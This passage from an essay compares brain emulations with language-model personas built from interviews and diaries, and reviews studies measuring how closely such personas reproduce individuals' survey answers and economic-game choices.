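Suppose a persona of the nurse signs up for a Portuguese course. An upload would do this because it had inherited whatever in her brain made her want to learn. The persona does it because she mentioned Portuguese in an interview and an engineer told the model to behave as she would. If someone deletes the sentence about Portuguese, the persona has no more reason to choose Portuguese than any other course. If someone changes the instruction to "sell insurance", it will probably do that instead, still speaking in her voice. These edits take a few seconds, while neuroscientists can't change a goal in a brain this precisely at all.

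Records also omit wants that the person hid. If the nurse disliked her manager but politely told the interviewer that they got on well, an upload of her brain would inherit the dislike, while a persona built from the interview would reflect her polite answer.

The model also has tendencies of its own. After a language model learns to predict text, companies usually train it further to be a helpful assistant. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites findings that this later training made models behave less like people, and that giving ordinary chat models a persona didn't improve their predictions about individuals.

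A persona in a loop could still be an agent under the plain definition. If the Portuguese course is full, it might look for another. A single instruction to live as the nurse would have lived might keep it acting for months without further orders. But somebody has to give it that first instruction, which an emulation wouldn't need.

### The argument from the diary

Zanichelli and colleagues classify a language model trained on a diary as a simulation because a diary contains far too little information to determine the brain state that produced it. As a rough estimate, someone who writes 300 words a day for 60 years produces about 6.6 million words, or 66 million bits at a generous ten bits per word. A human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so the diary provides about one bit for every 1.5 million synapses.

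Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention. If asked about it, the model would most likely make up something plausible, while a true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Rothblatt's mindware would make things up by design, since it fills gaps with guesses. Engineers could instruct a persona to admit when it doesn't know, but it would then claim to have forgotten things the person remembered and never wrote down.

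The usual reply is that a persona needs only enough of the brain state to behave the same way the person did. The mice in the virtual maze support this, because many of their neurons changed roles within weeks while their performance stayed the same. A language model also already contains much of what people have in common, so the records only have to supply what was different about this person.

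Rothblatt makes a version of this reply in *How Can a Mindclone Be an Exact Copy of a Person's Mind?* (2011). She concedes that a mindclone can't be an exact copy, but points out that people forget most of what happens to them, and argues that mindware could copy the pattern of forgetting. If someone's recorded conversations cover last week's sports scores in detail and last month's only vaguely, the mindclone would forget scores at the same rate. She adds that people who are close can largely infer each other's inner states from what they say and do, as she does with her spouse and her mother.

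The inference works between people partly because they have similar brains. When Rothblatt's mother says something loving, Rothblatt can assume that the words have roughly the same causes as they would if she said them herself. A language model can produce the same words by predicting text, so its words are much weaker evidence of love. The claim that behaviour needs less than the full brain state is stronger, and researchers can test part of it by measuring how well a few hours of records predict what people say and do.

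### How well personas match their originals

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues used an AI voice interviewer to talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a widely used questionnaire on social attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the personas can fairly be judged against how consistently the participants repeated their own answers.

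In this project's best-known result, personas built from the interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since rerun the test with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below shows each score divided by the participants' own consistency.

| How the answers were predicted | Answers matched | Share of the person's own consistency |
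|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A score of 85 per cent is less impressive when giving everyone the most common answer scores 75. Still, using the interview alone closes half the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency, and using the interview and survey together closes two thirds. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. This supports the reply to the diary argument, at least for survey questions.

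Other tests have been less favourable. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) introduced a public data set of 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions, collected over four rounds. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), personas built from these answers reached 71.7 per cent accuracy, or 87.7 per cent of the participants' own consistency, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects researchers looked for.

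In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited people from the same group back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They scored each persona by how close its answers came to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a persona that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. Personas with the full records averaged 0.748, and personas with only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

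Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers had personas that gave higher answers. The full records did help here, but the correlation between the personas' answers and the people's was only about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for personas given demographic facts alone.

A persona can score well on accuracy while capturing almost nothing specific to the individual. Suppose people rate jazz at 60 out of 100 on average, and the nurse rates it at 90. A persona that predicts 60 for everyone will often be close, but it will miss her love of jazz. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, therefore subtracted the average answer to each question and examined what was left, which for the nurse would be 30 points.

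In the Twin-2K-500 data, where participants answered some questions twice, 61.2 per cent of the variance in these differences was stable over time. A general tendency to give high or low answers accounted for 6.4 percentage points, and the other 54.8 were specific to a person and a question, like the nurse's love of jazz. The personas recovered about a tenth of this second part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent. In all four data sets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting that everyone would give the average answer was more accurate than using the language model.

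Part of the shortfall seems to come from the model. A simple statistical method that used the same records, plus other people's answers to the target question, explained 15.4 per cent of the variance in the differences, while the personas explained 5.3 per cent. But 15.4 per cent is still only a quarter of the stable part. The rest may not be in the records, as the diary argument predicts.

Park and colleagues may have got better results because they used a newer model, or because their interviews covered some of the same subjects as the survey. They estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions and give some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that personas did much better on questions about support for policies than on other questions. Decades of messages and recordings might also contain many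 more of a person's particular tastes than a few hours of questions can reveal.

### What survey answers leave untested

In a survey, every answer follows a question, so a persona never has to start anything. The professor who sat silent for years after his strokes could also answer questions sensibly, so a persona could match someone's survey answers perfectly and have no more drive than he did. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85 per cent figure also doesn't cover live interaction, the judgement of people who knew the person well, or change over time.

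Park and colleagues came closest to testing motivation with five economic games played for real money. One was the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, personas with both interview and survey data were off by 0.29 on average when predicting people's choices. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and when people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Having someone's life story didn't help the model predict what they would do with money at stake.

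The personas' choices were also closer than people's to the ones that would earn the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how those values affect their behaviour when incentives change. If so, longer interviews might not solve the problem, and a mindfile would need records of what people did when it meant giving something up.
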